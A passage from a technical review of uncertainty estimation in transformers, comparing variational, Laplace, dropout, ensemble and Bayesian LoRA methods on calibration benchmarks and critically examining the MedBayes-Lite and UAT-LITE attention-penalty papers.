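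| Parameters | Perplexity with AdamW | Perplexity with IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

Averaging over samples from the posterior lowered the perplexity further, but only with more than eight samples. The gains are modest, but they show that variational training need not make a language model worse. Perplexity alone cannot establish whether the variances are larger where the model lacks knowledge.

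The evidence on calibration comes from image classifiers. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an expected calibration error of 6.6% with AdamW, 3.5% with IVON's mean network and 2.2% when predictions were averaged over 64 networks sampled from IVON's posterior. More than half of the improvement came from training with IVON instead of AdamW, without averaging at test time.

Nobody seems to have since pretrained a larger language model with a distribution over all its weights. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) again used the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and added a correction to IVON's updates. The correction improved perplexity but did not speed up training, because tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same computation.

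### Posteriors from ordinary training

Other methods leave the training objective alone and get a distribution in some other way.

The Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and fits a Gaussian around them. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature at that point:

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\ (F + \gamma I)^{-1}\big)$$

$F$ approximates the curvature of the loss summed over the training data, and $\gamma$ comes from the prior. If the total curvature for a single weight is 400, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. Unlike a diagonal Gaussian, this approximation can include correlations between weights. But $F$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so practical versions simplify it heavily or cover only the last layer. The approximation also describes only the region immediately around one solution.

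Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training if the model was already trained with dropout. Its weakness is that a developer normally picks the dropout rate by hand. A rate of 0.1 zeroes a tenth of the units whether the model has trained on a thousand examples or a billion, whereas a posterior should narrow with more data. *Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (Jing, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes BayesFormer, a 2022 design by Sankararaman, Wang and Fang, as adapting dropout to transformers so that it approximates variational inference.

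An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Averaging their predicted probabilities is like averaging over a few posterior samples, though training isn't guaranteed to find solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. Training compute and storage grow with the number of networks.

Shen and colleagues compared all four approaches on one small image classifier, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They applied the Laplace approximation only to the last layer.

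| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.0% | 0.589 | 7.4% |
| SGD, a simpler optimiser | 91.9% | 0.288 | 4.0% |
| Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 3.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.8% |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 1.4% |
| Mixture of five IVON posteriors | 94.4% | 0.179 | 2.9% |

Switching between ordinary optimisers made more difference than using some of the Bayesian methods. Combining separately trained networks gave the best accuracy and NLL, but not the best ECE.

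### Distributions over a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model without changing its original weights. For a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the developer freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows. The layer then computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

With $n = d = 4096$ and a rank $r$ of 8, $W_0$ has 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536. A posterior over this adapter, $\Delta = (A, B)$, is far easier to approximate than one over $W_0$. The prediction then averages over $p(\Delta \mid \mathcal{D})$ with $W_0$ fixed, and $\mathcal{D}$ is now only the fine-tuning data.

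Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, reimplemented the main methods and compared them under the same conditions. Laplace-LoRA, from 2024, applies the Laplace approximation to an adapter after training. It then replaces the network $f$ by its tangent in the adapter weights, with $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the logits:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

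This makes the logits Gaussian with covariance $J \Sigma J^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the adapter weights. The method computes the distribution over logits directly from the distribution over weights, without computing distributions for the activations in between.

Bayesian LoRA by Backprop (BLoB), also from 2024, is variational. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $A$ during fine-tuning and gives $B$ a single value. Each run draws fresh noise $\epsilon$ and uses the weights

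$$W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \epsilon)$$

ScalaBL (2025) keeps single values for the entries of $A$ and $B$ and places a vector $s$ of $r$ random scaling factors between them, so that $W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$. At rank 8, it learns eight variances for each adapted weight matrix, compared with the 32,768 that BLoB would need in the example above.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter. It first rewrites the adapter using the singular values of $B$, so it can put less noise where a change would have more effect. A single number sets the overall noise level, and TFB searches for the largest value that keeps the loss on a chosen dataset within a small tolerance. In their tests, Samplawski and colleagues used the fine-tuning data as that dataset and set the tolerance at 0.003.

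Newer methods vary where the randomness enters:

- *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) puts random masks on the adapter's ranks instead of a distribution on every weight.
- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) derives the distribution over the weights from a smaller set of random variables. It reports cuts in ECE of up to 84% on models with up to 30 billion parameters, for about 1.2 times the training cost of LoRA.
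- *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Langevin sampling, which adds noise to the training steps so that the weights wander through plausible settings.
- C-LoRA, by Rahmati and colleagues, adapts the uncertainty to each input, as *BaRA* (2026) describes. *BaRA* itself varies the adapter's rank with the input.
- Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, also make the noise depend on the input, and found that this improved accuracy as well as calibration.

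Noise that depends on the input may well be useful, but it is hard to interpret. The posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ depends on the training data and is the same for every question. A distribution that changes with the question can also include aleatoric uncertainty, so its spread no longer measures only the uncertainty about the weights that remains after training.

### How well the adapter methods work

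Samplawski and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put adapters on the query and value matrices of every attention layer and on the output layer, and kept the embeddings, key matrices and feed-forward parts fixed. The sampling methods averaged ten runs.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on Winogrande, a test of common sense with two options per question. The researchers fine-tuned the model on either 640 or 10,234 examples.

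| Method | Accuracy (640) | ECE (640) | NLL (640) | Accuracy (10,234) | ECE (10,234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 76.0% | 22.7% | 2.61 | 85.9% | 5.3% |
| With temperature scaling | 76.0% | 12.6% | 0.58 | 85.9% | 5.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.9% | 22.5% | 2.37 | 85.7% | 5.3% |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 76.0% | 19.8% | 1.80 | 85.2% | 5.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.0% | 18.9% | 0.61 | 85.9% | 2.3% |
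| TFB | 76.1% | 19.9% | 1.87 | 85.7% | 4.1% |
| ScalaBL | 76.1% | 12.5% | 0.65 | 82.5% | 2.3% |
| BLoB | 77.1% | 10.8% | 0.61 | 85.0% | 3.5% |

With 640 examples, ordinary fine-tuning made the model badly overconfident, and BLoB more than halved the error in its confidence. Dropout barely reduced that error, although it had worked well on the image classifier. With 10,234 examples, ordinary fine-tuning produced a much smaller error.

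Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, nearly matched BLoB on ECE with the small training set and had a slightly lower NLL. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor because the researchers fitted the temperature on a separate set of 30,164 labelled questions, which a developer with 640 training examples would not have. Still, fitting a single number requires far fewer questions than that. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is probably the easier choice for someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier.

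A model can also have a low ECE when it has learned almost nothing. On the same 640 examples, the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with BLoB had an ECE of 1.6%, but its accuracy was 50.1%, about the same as guessing. With ordinary LoRA, it reached 57.4%. The BLoB version was well calibrated because its confidence was also near 50%. Over-pruning would have this effect, although the experiment did not examine the cause.

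Laplace-LoRA gave inconsistent results. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 7.9% to 42.9% and lowered its accuracy from 91.2% to 87.9%. It also used much more memory than the other methods.

A posterior should help most on unfamiliar data. In one test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on elementary science questions and then given harder questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. In physics its accuracy was about 30% with any method, close to the 25% expected from guessing. ECE was 38% for ordinary LoRA, 35% for the ensemble, 29% for Laplace-LoRA, 19% for temperature scaling and 16% for BLoB. BLoB had the lowest ECE of the nine methods tested, but its confidence was still far from its accuracy.

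The researchers also added noise to medical images and asked an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model questions about them. With ordinary LoRA, the entropy of the model's predictions stayed low on the questions it got wrong. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA made the predictions much less certain, but so did temperature scaling.

The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning, where a model chooses its own training examples. Starting from 10 labelled examples, each method repeatedly picked 10 more and trained a new adapter. The Bayesian methods chose the examples with the highest mutual information, and the others chose those with the highest predictive entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL, and ScalaBL did especially well. Mutual information should suit this task better than any rescaled confidence. However, each method both chose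 the examples and learned from them, so some of the advantage may come from learning better from tiny training sets. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's small number of random variables helped it do so.

### What an adapter posterior can know

In the earlier example, the date of a village church hardly appeared in the pretraining text. Whatever the model learned about that date is in $W_0$, which has one value per weight. The adapter posterior describes which adapters fit the fine-tuning data, assuming $W_0$ is exactly right.

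The variance identity from the first section shows what is missing. For an output $f$, the variance due to uncertain weights splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{W_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\Delta(f \mid W_0)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{W_0}\big(\mathbb{E}_\Delta[f \mid W_0]\big)$$

An adapter posterior estimates only the first part, and only for one value of $W_0$. No adapter method measures the second part, which is the disagreement between models that other, equally plausible pretraining runs would have produced.

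Such a posterior can still indirectly reflect gaps in pretraining. If the model gives two years nearly equal logits, a small random change to the query and value matrices may reverse their order, and different samples will then give different years. This disagreement measures how easily the answer changes, so it will miss a wrong date whose logit is far above the others in the pretrained model.

More fine-tuning data make the limitation worse, because they narrow the adapter posterior until all its samples give nearly the same answers, while the gaps left by pretraining may remain. On Winogrande, the methods' scores converged as the training set grew, which is consistent with this explanation. Samplawski and colleagues found Bayesian adapters most useful when the base model knew little about the subject and there were few training examples.

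Judged against the five conditions for an end-to-end treatment, sampling an adapter carries uncertainty from the first attention layer to the output, including through the attention weights, because the queries vary. It falls short at the input, where it treats the embeddings as known, and it also treats as known nearly everything the model learned from its pretraining text.

### Updating a posterior as data arrive

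One attraction of a posterior is that it can serve as the prior for the next piece of data:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_k) \propto p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_{k-1})\; p(\text{new data} \mid \theta)$$

A model could then learn from one example at a time without storing the old ones. Jing and colleagues do this with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements. The filter moves an estimate toward each new measurement, and moves it less when the estimate is more certain. For example, if an estimate of 0 and a measurement of 2 both have a variance of 1, the estimate moves halfway, to 1, and its variance falls to 0.5.

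The method freezes the transformer and replaces its final linear layer with a small Bayesian neural network. For each new example, a forward pass computes means and variances up to the output. A backward pass then compares the output with the correct answer and updates the distribution of each weight in the small network, from its last layer to its first.

The test was a simple control task, very different from language modeling. A transformer with two layers and a hidden dimension of 16 had learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, and then had to adapt to a pendulum ten times as heavy and ten times as long. The Kalman method, which kept only one example at a time, had a higher success rate than retraining on batches of 10 to 50 stored examples. Unlike the Kalman method, retraining also sometimes performed worse as new batches replaced old ones.

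Jing and colleagues describe the pretrained weights as the prior, but pretraining supplies only its means. The starting variance is a small number chosen to keep the calculation stable, so this method also lacks information about how well the pretraining data determined each weight.

### Are these distributions really posteriors?

Critics of Bayesian deep learning doubt that such approximations should be called Bayesian. One reason is that the true posterior has many separate peaks, and a Gaussian covers only one. Some peaks are harmless duplicates. For example, reordering the 3,072 hidden units in any feed-forward part of the smallest GPT-2, along with their weights, gives the same function. Other peaks matter because they correspond to models that make different predictions. The image results above support this objection, since a mixture of five IVON posteriors beat a single one on accuracy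 and NLL. They also suggest such a mixture as a remedy, though it takes five times as much training compute. The evidence is mixed for adapters, where ten separately trained adapters did worse than BLoB's single Gaussian on the small Winogrande set.

The prior is another weak point. Most methods use a Gaussian centred on zero because it is convenient, and nobody believes that it describes what we know about a transformer's weights in advance. Cinquin and colleagues found that inference over weights worked poorly in transformers and partly blamed the prior. The prior matters most for weights that the data hardly constrain. In IVON's formula, $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$, $h$ is close to zero for such a weight, so the standard deviation depends almost entirely on $\delta$, which the prior sets. Defenders of the Gaussian prior can reply that ordinary training with weight decay makes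 the same assumption and that plentiful data will outweigh it, but the second point does not hold for these weights.

The most awkward finding concerns "cold" posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks often predict better if one sharpens the posterior by raising it to a power:

$$p_T(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

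If the model and prior were right, $T = 1$ should do best on average. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used much more accurate sampling and found that the effect largely disappeared when they stopped training on altered copies of the images, which distort the count of independent examples. Others have attributed the effect to badly chosen priors and to carefully selected training labels, which carry more information than the likelihood assumes. On these accounts, researchers have specified the problem wrongly, and Bayes' rule is sound.

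Posteriors over language-model adapters are very cold in practice. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), which applies IVON to LoRA, sets $\lambda$ to 500,000 for its smaller datasets. One of these, the Winogrande set, has 640 examples, so each example is counted about 780 times. For the same curvature, this makes every standard deviation about 28 times smaller than it would be with $\lambda = N$. BLoB similarly has an adjustable factor on its KL term, and TFB sets its noise by how much the loss is allowed to rise. Shen and colleagues defend values of $\lambda$ other than $N$ as a way to handle a misspecified model, and prefer the broader term "variational learning" for the general method.

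Some direct evidence suggests that the approximations can come close to the exact posterior. In a 2021 competition, organisers used hundreds of TPU chips to compute reference posteriors for small networks and judged entries by how closely their predictions matched those of the references. A mixture of posteriors from an early version of IVON won both tracks. No such reference exists for a language model, so researchers can only judge the width of its posterior by how well the resulting predictions do. Even a propagation method that passes the variances on perfectly will pass on any error in that width.

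## What is uncertain about a token's embedding, and can attention use it?

A token enters a transformer through the embedding table, so a full treatment of uncertainty has to begin there. Before transformers existed, researchers had already represented words as probability distributions, but the spread of those distributions did not always reflect a lack of data. Two recent methods estimate how uncertain each token's embedding is and use the estimate to adjust attention, but it is again unclear whether the estimate reflects a lack of data.

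### Word vectors with a spread

Many word embeddings of the 2010s came from skip-gram, a method that learns one vector per word by training it to predict neighbouring words. Vilnis and McCallum (2014), in *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, replaced each vector with a Gaussian that had a learned mean and variance. They trained 50-dimensional Gaussians for about 280,000 words on 3 billion tokens of text. One of their measures of similarity was the overlap between two Gaussians:

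$$E(i,j) = \log \mathcal{N}(0;\ \mu_i - \mu_j,\ \Sigma_i + \Sigma_j)$$

Training raised this value for words that occurred near each other until it exceeded the value for randomly chosen pairs by a set margin.

The learned variances mostly described breadth of meaning. Among words related to "feeling", for example, "sense" and "mind" had large variances and "joviality" had a small one. The uncommon word "coldness" also had a large variance, because it has several meanings. But frequent words tended to have larger variances too. Vilnis and McCallum suggest that training often drew common words as random partners, and that a large variance helped to avoid the resulting penalty.

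Epistemic uncertainty about a word's vector should shrink as the word becomes more frequent, because training has more evidence about it. But Bražinskas, Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Embedding Words as Distributions with a Bayesian Skip-gram Model*, reimplemented the Gaussian embeddings and confirmed that their variances grew with frequency.

In their own model, every occurrence of a word $w$ has a hidden meaning $z$, drawn from a distribution specific to that word. The meaning then determines which context words $c$ are likely:

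$$p(c \mid w) = \int p(c \mid z)\, p(z \mid w)\, dz$$

In this model, "kiwi" has a broad distribution covering a fruit, a bird and a New Zealander, and a context containing "flightless" narrows it. The variances did not grow with word frequency. On one dataset of word pairs such as "kiwi" and "fruit", using the variances to pick the more general word was correct 67% of the time, compared with at most 58% for the Gaussian embeddings and 55% for choosing the more frequent word. On another dataset, choosing the more frequent word worked slightly better than any of the models.

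This spread does not disappear with more text, because "kiwi" still has several meanings. Bražinskas and colleagues contrast this spread with that in earlier Bayesian embeddings, where each word has one fixed but unknown vector and the distribution narrows to a point with more data.

Barkan (2016), in *Bayesian Neural Word Embedding*, gives an example of such a posterior. Every word vector starts with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the data then increase its precision, the inverse of its covariance:

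$$P_i = \tau I + \sum_j c_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[v_j v_j^\top]$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision of the prior, $v_j$ is the vector of a context word, and $c_{ij}$ is a positive number that comes from the approximation. The sum covers the word's actual neighbours and some randomly drawn words. Rare words have fewer terms in the sum and so keep more of their prior variance. In one dimension, if $\tau = 1$ and each pair adds 0.1 to the precision, a word with ten pairs has a variance of 0.5, and a word with 10,000 pairs has a variance of about 0.001.

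*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) found this pattern in GloVe, a method that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together. It estimated a multivariate normal distribution for each word's vector, and the variance fell smoothly as the word's frequency rose. The vectors for common words such as "she" and "large" were well determined, while those for "rigs" and "illumination" were much less certain.

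### From word vectors to a transformer's embedding table

Barkan's reasoning roughly applies to a transformer's embedding table. A passage of text can adjust a token's input embedding only if the passage contains that token. GPT-2 also uses the same table to compute its output, so every token's embedding gets some gradient at every step, but tokens that the model rarely predicts get very little.

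The IVON optimiser from the previous section already provides variances for such a table. The data hardly constrain a rare token's embedding, so its standard deviations should stay near the largest value the prior allows. One could check this by plotting embedding variances against token counts in the GPT-2 models trained with IVON.

Even an ideal posterior over the embedding table would miss much of a model's uncertainty. A tokeniser usually splits a rare word into common fragments. "Kakapo", the name of a flightless parrot, might become three pieces that each occur in thousands of other words. Their embeddings can be well determined even if the training data hardly mentions the bird, because the later layers have to combine the pieces and retrieve the facts. The same is true of the earlier village church example, where every word in the prompt is common.

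### Two ways to discount uncertain tokens

*MedBayes-Lite* (November 2025) and *UAT-LITE* (February 2026), both with Elias Hossain as lead author, switch on dropout in a trained transformer and measure how much each token's embedding varies between runs. They do not estimate a posterior over the embedding table.

In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Run the model $M$ times with dropout and record the embedding $z_j^{(m)}$ of each token $j$.
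2. Compute the token's uncertainty as its average squared distance from the mean embedding, $U_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert z_j^{(m)} - \bar z_j\rVert^2$.
3. Reduce the attention weights on uncertain tokens and renormalise them, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, e^{-\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, e^{-\lambda U_k}}$$

4. Compute the confidence $1 - H(p)/\log K$ from the probabilities of the $K$ possible answers, and refer the case to a person if the confidence is too low.

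The pseudocode leaves out the renormalisation in step 3, so the attention weights would add up to less than one and the layer would also pass on a weaker signal. With renormalisation, the step is equivalent to subtracting $\lambda U_j$ from the token's attention score before the softmax. A token with higher uncertainty then always loses weight relative to one with lower uncertainty, and if every token has the same $U$, the weights stay the same.

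Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use the average standard deviation over the $d$ entries of the embedding and apply the penalty to the raw score $s_{ij}$:

$$U_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathrm{Std}_m\big(z_{jk}^{(m)}\big), \qquad \tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij}\, e^{-\lambda U_j}$$

The dropout rates are 0.1 for embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward parts. The usual settings are $\lambda = 0.5$ and ten passes. Each pass uses the value of $U$ from the passes before it. The first two passes have no penalty because measuring spread takes at least two earlier samples. The pseudocode averages the logits from all the passes, which can give a more confident prediction than averaging the probabilities, as an earlier example showed.

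Multiplying a raw score is different from multiplying an attention weight, because raw scores can be negative. Suppose a token can attend to two tokens with scores of 2 and −2, and the penalty factor is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other.

| Score of the penalised token | Its ordinary weight | MedBayes-Lite | UAT-LITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.953 |
| −2 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.047 |

In the bottom row, UAT-LITE shrinks the score toward zero, from −2 to −1. This brings it closer to the other token's score and more than doubles the weight of the token the method is supposed to discount. Hossain and colleagues describe their factor as equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the logit, but this is true only of the MedBayes-Lite version.

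They also tried applying the factor to the queries, keys or values. The key version had the lowest calibration error on two of three tasks, but it sharply reduced accuracy on the third, so they favoured the query version and label it the default. Scaling token $i$'s query multiplies all its scores by the same number:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T_i)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/T_i)}, \qquad T_i = e^{\lambda U_i}$$

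This gives each query its own temperature. A token with a high $U$ spreads its attention more evenly over the other tokens without changing their ranking. Other tokens' attention to it does not change in that layer, so the default version does not discount unreliable tokens.

### What dropout measures in an embedding

$U$ is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty in both methods. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a rare medical term, whose embedding should vary more because the model saw it less often, but the arithmetic of dropout does not support this.

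Standard dropout sets an entry $x$ to zero with probability $p$ and otherwise divides it by $1-p$, which keeps the average at $x$. Write the result as $z = bx/(1-p)$, where $b$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The variance of $b$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{x^2\, p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2} = x^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathrm{Std}(z) = |x|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At $p = 0.1$ the square root is exactly one third, so with enough passes UAT-LITE's $U$ is one third of the average absolute value of the embedding's entries. One could compute it from the embedding without running the model. At MedBayes-Lite's preferred rate of 0.3, MedBayes-Lite's $U$ is $3/7$ of the embedding's squared length.

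Neither formula includes the amount of training data. Two tokens with equally large embedding entries get the same $U$, even if one occurred ten times in training and the other ten million times. Frequency can affect $U$ only by changing the size of the entries, and that effect could be in the wrong direction. In a model that doesn't normalise its embeddings, a token rarely seen in training might keep its small starting values and appear unusually certain.

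BERT, the Google model used in most of the UAT-LITE experiments, normalises each embedding before applying dropout, so the average size should differ little between tokens. If that average is 0.6, then $U$ is 0.2 and the temperature $T$ is $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. The default version would then have nearly the same effect as running every attention layer at a slightly higher temperature.

Hossain and colleagues ran several tests to rule out embedding size as the explanation. In one, they multiplied all the embeddings by 0.5, 2 or 4 and compared the ranking of tokens by $U$ before and after. Doubling the embeddings should double every $U$ or, if normalisation cancels the change in scale, leave it about the same. In either case the ranking should barely change, with a rank correlation near 1, but the reported correlations were only 0.10 to 0.23.

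The test probably defined $U$ differently, as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), because its results at the original scale match, digit for digit, those the paper lists elsewhere for that measure. Dropout makes the absolute value of this ratio one third for every nonzero entry of every token. Any ranking would then come mainly from the random dropout masks, so a weak correlation is unsurprising.

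In a second test, $U$ had almost no correlation with the length of the embedding (−0.01 on one dataset and −0.03 on another). Hossain and colleagues conclude that length does not explain $U$. But the test would also show no correlation if it used the coefficient of variation, or if it measured length before normalisation and $U$ afterwards.

The best evidence for $U$ is a rank correlation of 0.41 with mutual information on one dataset. The linear correlation on that dataset was only 0.08, and on the other dataset the rank and linear correlations were 0.17 and 0.01. Embedding size may be linked to uncertain predictions, for example because different kinds of words have embeddings of different sizes, but that would not mean $U$ measures how much data the model had seen.

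A third test compared four definitions of $U$. Three gave identical results to four decimal places, even though one sums the variances of all the entries (768 in BERT's base version) and another averages their standard deviations. Such different penalties should have changed the predictions at least slightly. Perhaps the code rescaled them to the same size, or the value of $U$ had no effect in those runs.

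### Results on medical questions

Hossain and colleagues tested MedBayes-Lite on three medical datasets. PubMedQA asks questions about research abstracts, MedQA contains multiple-choice exam questions, and MIMIC-III contains hospital records, which they used to predict whether patients would die in hospital. The models included ClinicalBERT and other encoders (models that read a whole text and classify it), as well as GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

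Hossain and colleagues report large improvements, with 32% to 48% less overconfidence across the benchmarks. ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.113 with GPT-2 trained on PubMedQA and tested on MedQA, and from 0.026 to 0.017 with GPT-4 and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. However, the lowest ECE in a comparison on MedQA came from isotonic regression, which only adjusts the output confidence, using a curve fitted to labelled examples.

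There is good reason to doubt these results, because the paper does not explain how the method was applied to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI provides both models only as a service, so outside researchers cannot switch on dropout inside them or change their attention weights.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. One of its measures combines the share of questions a model answers with its accuracy on them, and equals 1 only if the model answers every question correctly. The paper reports a value of 1.0 for ClinicalBERT on MedQA without dropout. In the UAT-LITE experiments, the baseline got 24.6% of MedQA questions right, about the same as guessing among four options. The text also gives a fall of 0.42 in GPT-4's severity-weighted calibration error, but the table shows a fall from 0.31 to 0.12.

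### Results on general language tasks

The evidence for UAT-LITE is more detailed, and all of it comes from encoders related to BERT. The three main tasks were deciding whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). This table shows the ECE of BERT-base, with ten passes for the dropout methods.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
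|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.1868 | 0.0816 | 0.0531 | 0.1072 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0788 | 0.0148 | 0.0163 | 0.0366 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.1600 | 0.0565 | 0.0501 | 0.0889 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.1647 | 0.0638 | 0.0608 | 0.0964 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.0760 | 0.0201 | 0.0191 | 0.0384 |

UAT-LITE reduced average ECE by 10%, with a 22% reduction on MNLI and an increase on SST-2. The abstract's "approximately 20%" comes from another set of results in the same paper, where the average falls from 0.117 to 0.094. Most of the difference is due to the MNLI baseline, which is 0.110 in that set and 0.0816 in this one.

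Temperature scaling did far better than UAT-LITE on all three tasks, and combining the two was slightly worse on average than temperature scaling alone. SNGP, a method that changes both the architecture and the training, had an even lower average of 0.010. Hossain and colleagues warn that SNGP's score can depend on implementation details.

The comparison with plain Monte Carlo dropout counts more against UAT-LITE because it isolates the change to attention. Plain dropout had a lower ECE on every task, which suggests that the attention penalty made calibration slightly worse. The other set of results suggests that the penalty helped, because dropout at UAT-LITE's rates but without the penalty barely improved on ordinary BERT, with an average ECE of 0.116.

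The strength of the penalty also made little difference. On SQuAD 2.0 with ten passes, ECE was 0.065 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.068 at 0.5 and 0.064 at 1.0. Hossain and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the penalty hardly affected the result. In the main results, the same method had an ECE of 0.165 on SQuAD 2.0, more than twice these values, so comparisons between the experiments are risky.

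Better calibration did not lead to better selective prediction. AURC improved on SQuAD 2.0, but only from 0.3186 to 0.3177. Of the other five datasets, it was unchanged on one and got worse on four, including MNLI and a set of longer film reviews.

The model made one striking gain on HANS, a test built to catch models that judge sentence pairs by superficial similarity, mostly by becoming more willing to answer that the second sentence does not follow from the first. For one type of sentence, accuracy on pairs where that is the right answer rose from 34% to 56%. The model also got more of the other pairs wrong, so accuracy on all pairs of that type rose only from 47.5% to 48.1%.

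Larger models may not benefit either. In a comparison of BERT models with 4 to 335 million parameters, UAT-LITE reduced ECE by 58% in a small version but increased it by 13% in the largest. The paper doesn't test any models that generate text.

### The cost of repeated passes

Hossain and colleagues measured MedBayes-Lite's time per question rising from 32 to 60 milliseconds with ten passes, an increase of 88%, and to 299 milliseconds with fifty. Yet they describe its computational overhead as below 3%, and elsewhere put the increase in running time with ten passes at under 10%. The method adds no parameters, but a low parameter overhead does not indicate how fast it runs.

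Even the 88% is probably too low. The runs of ten, twenty and fifty passes all took about 6 milliseconds per pass, but the baseline took 32 milliseconds for one. An ensemble of five models supposedly took 31 milliseconds, slightly less than one model. The baseline may therefore include a fixed delay, or the program may have run the repeated passes in parallel. If an ordinary pass also takes about 6 milliseconds, ten passes take roughly ten times as long.

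UAT-LITE's timings are more realistic. On an Nvidia A100 chip, running ten passes one after another increased the time for a batch of 32 texts from 63 to 1,427 milliseconds, a factor of 22.7. Temperature scaling takes less than a millisecond. Hossain and colleagues recommend UAT-LITE only for offline work or selected difficult cases.

### Steering attention with a number

Even if $U$ perfectly measured how little data the model had about each token, using it to reduce attention would differ from propagating uncertainty through attention.

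Suppose a token's embedding has two equally plausible values, one giving an attention score of 3 and the other a score of −3, and the only other token has a score of 0. The uncertain token's attention weight is then either 0.95 or 0.05. Propagation keeps this spread, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the next layer receives an uncertain input. A steering method starts from the average score of 0, which gives a weight of 0.5, and reduces that weight to perhaps 0.4. The next layer then receives an input based only on 0.4, without the information that the weight could have been 0.95 or 0.05.

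Reducing attention to an uncertain token may also be the wrong response. In a clinical note, the name of a rare drug could be the most informative word. If the embedding of that name is uncertain, the prediction should be less certain too, but attending less to the name may instead produce a confident prediction based on the rest of the note.

The Kalman filter in the previous section can give less weight to a noisy measurement because it has other measurements of the same quantity. This reasoning does not justify steering, because the words of a note carry different information, and "patient" and "daily" cannot supply the name of the drug.

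Repeated dropout passes carry noise through every layer, as any Monte Carlo sampling does, but this needs no penalty on attention. Hossain and colleagues also divided the output variance among groups of layers for two questions from SQuAD 2.0, one answerable and one not. Dropout in the embeddings accounted for less than 4% of the variance for both questions, and each group's share differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between them.

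*MedBayes-Lite* makes the stronger claim of "full, end-to-end uncertainty propagation". Read literally, its pseudocode reduces the sampled embeddings to one number per token, then computes a single set of attention weights and a single set of answer probabilities. If the final prediction does average over complete dropout passes, uncertainty passes through the layers. Even then, it starts from noise that reflects the size of the embeddings, so the method does not meet the first condition for an end-to-end treatment.

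A separate problem is that the paper's breakdown of the total uncertainty adds a third term, for attention, to the usual two parts of the variance. Those two parts already add up to the total, so the sum is correct only if the third term is zero.

The older work on word vectors is a better starting point. Vilnis and McCallum calculate how much the dot product of two uncertain vectors varies, given the mean and variance of each, as does Barkan. An attention score is also a dot product, so a similar calculation can give its variance.

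## How do a mean and a variance pass through an attention layer?

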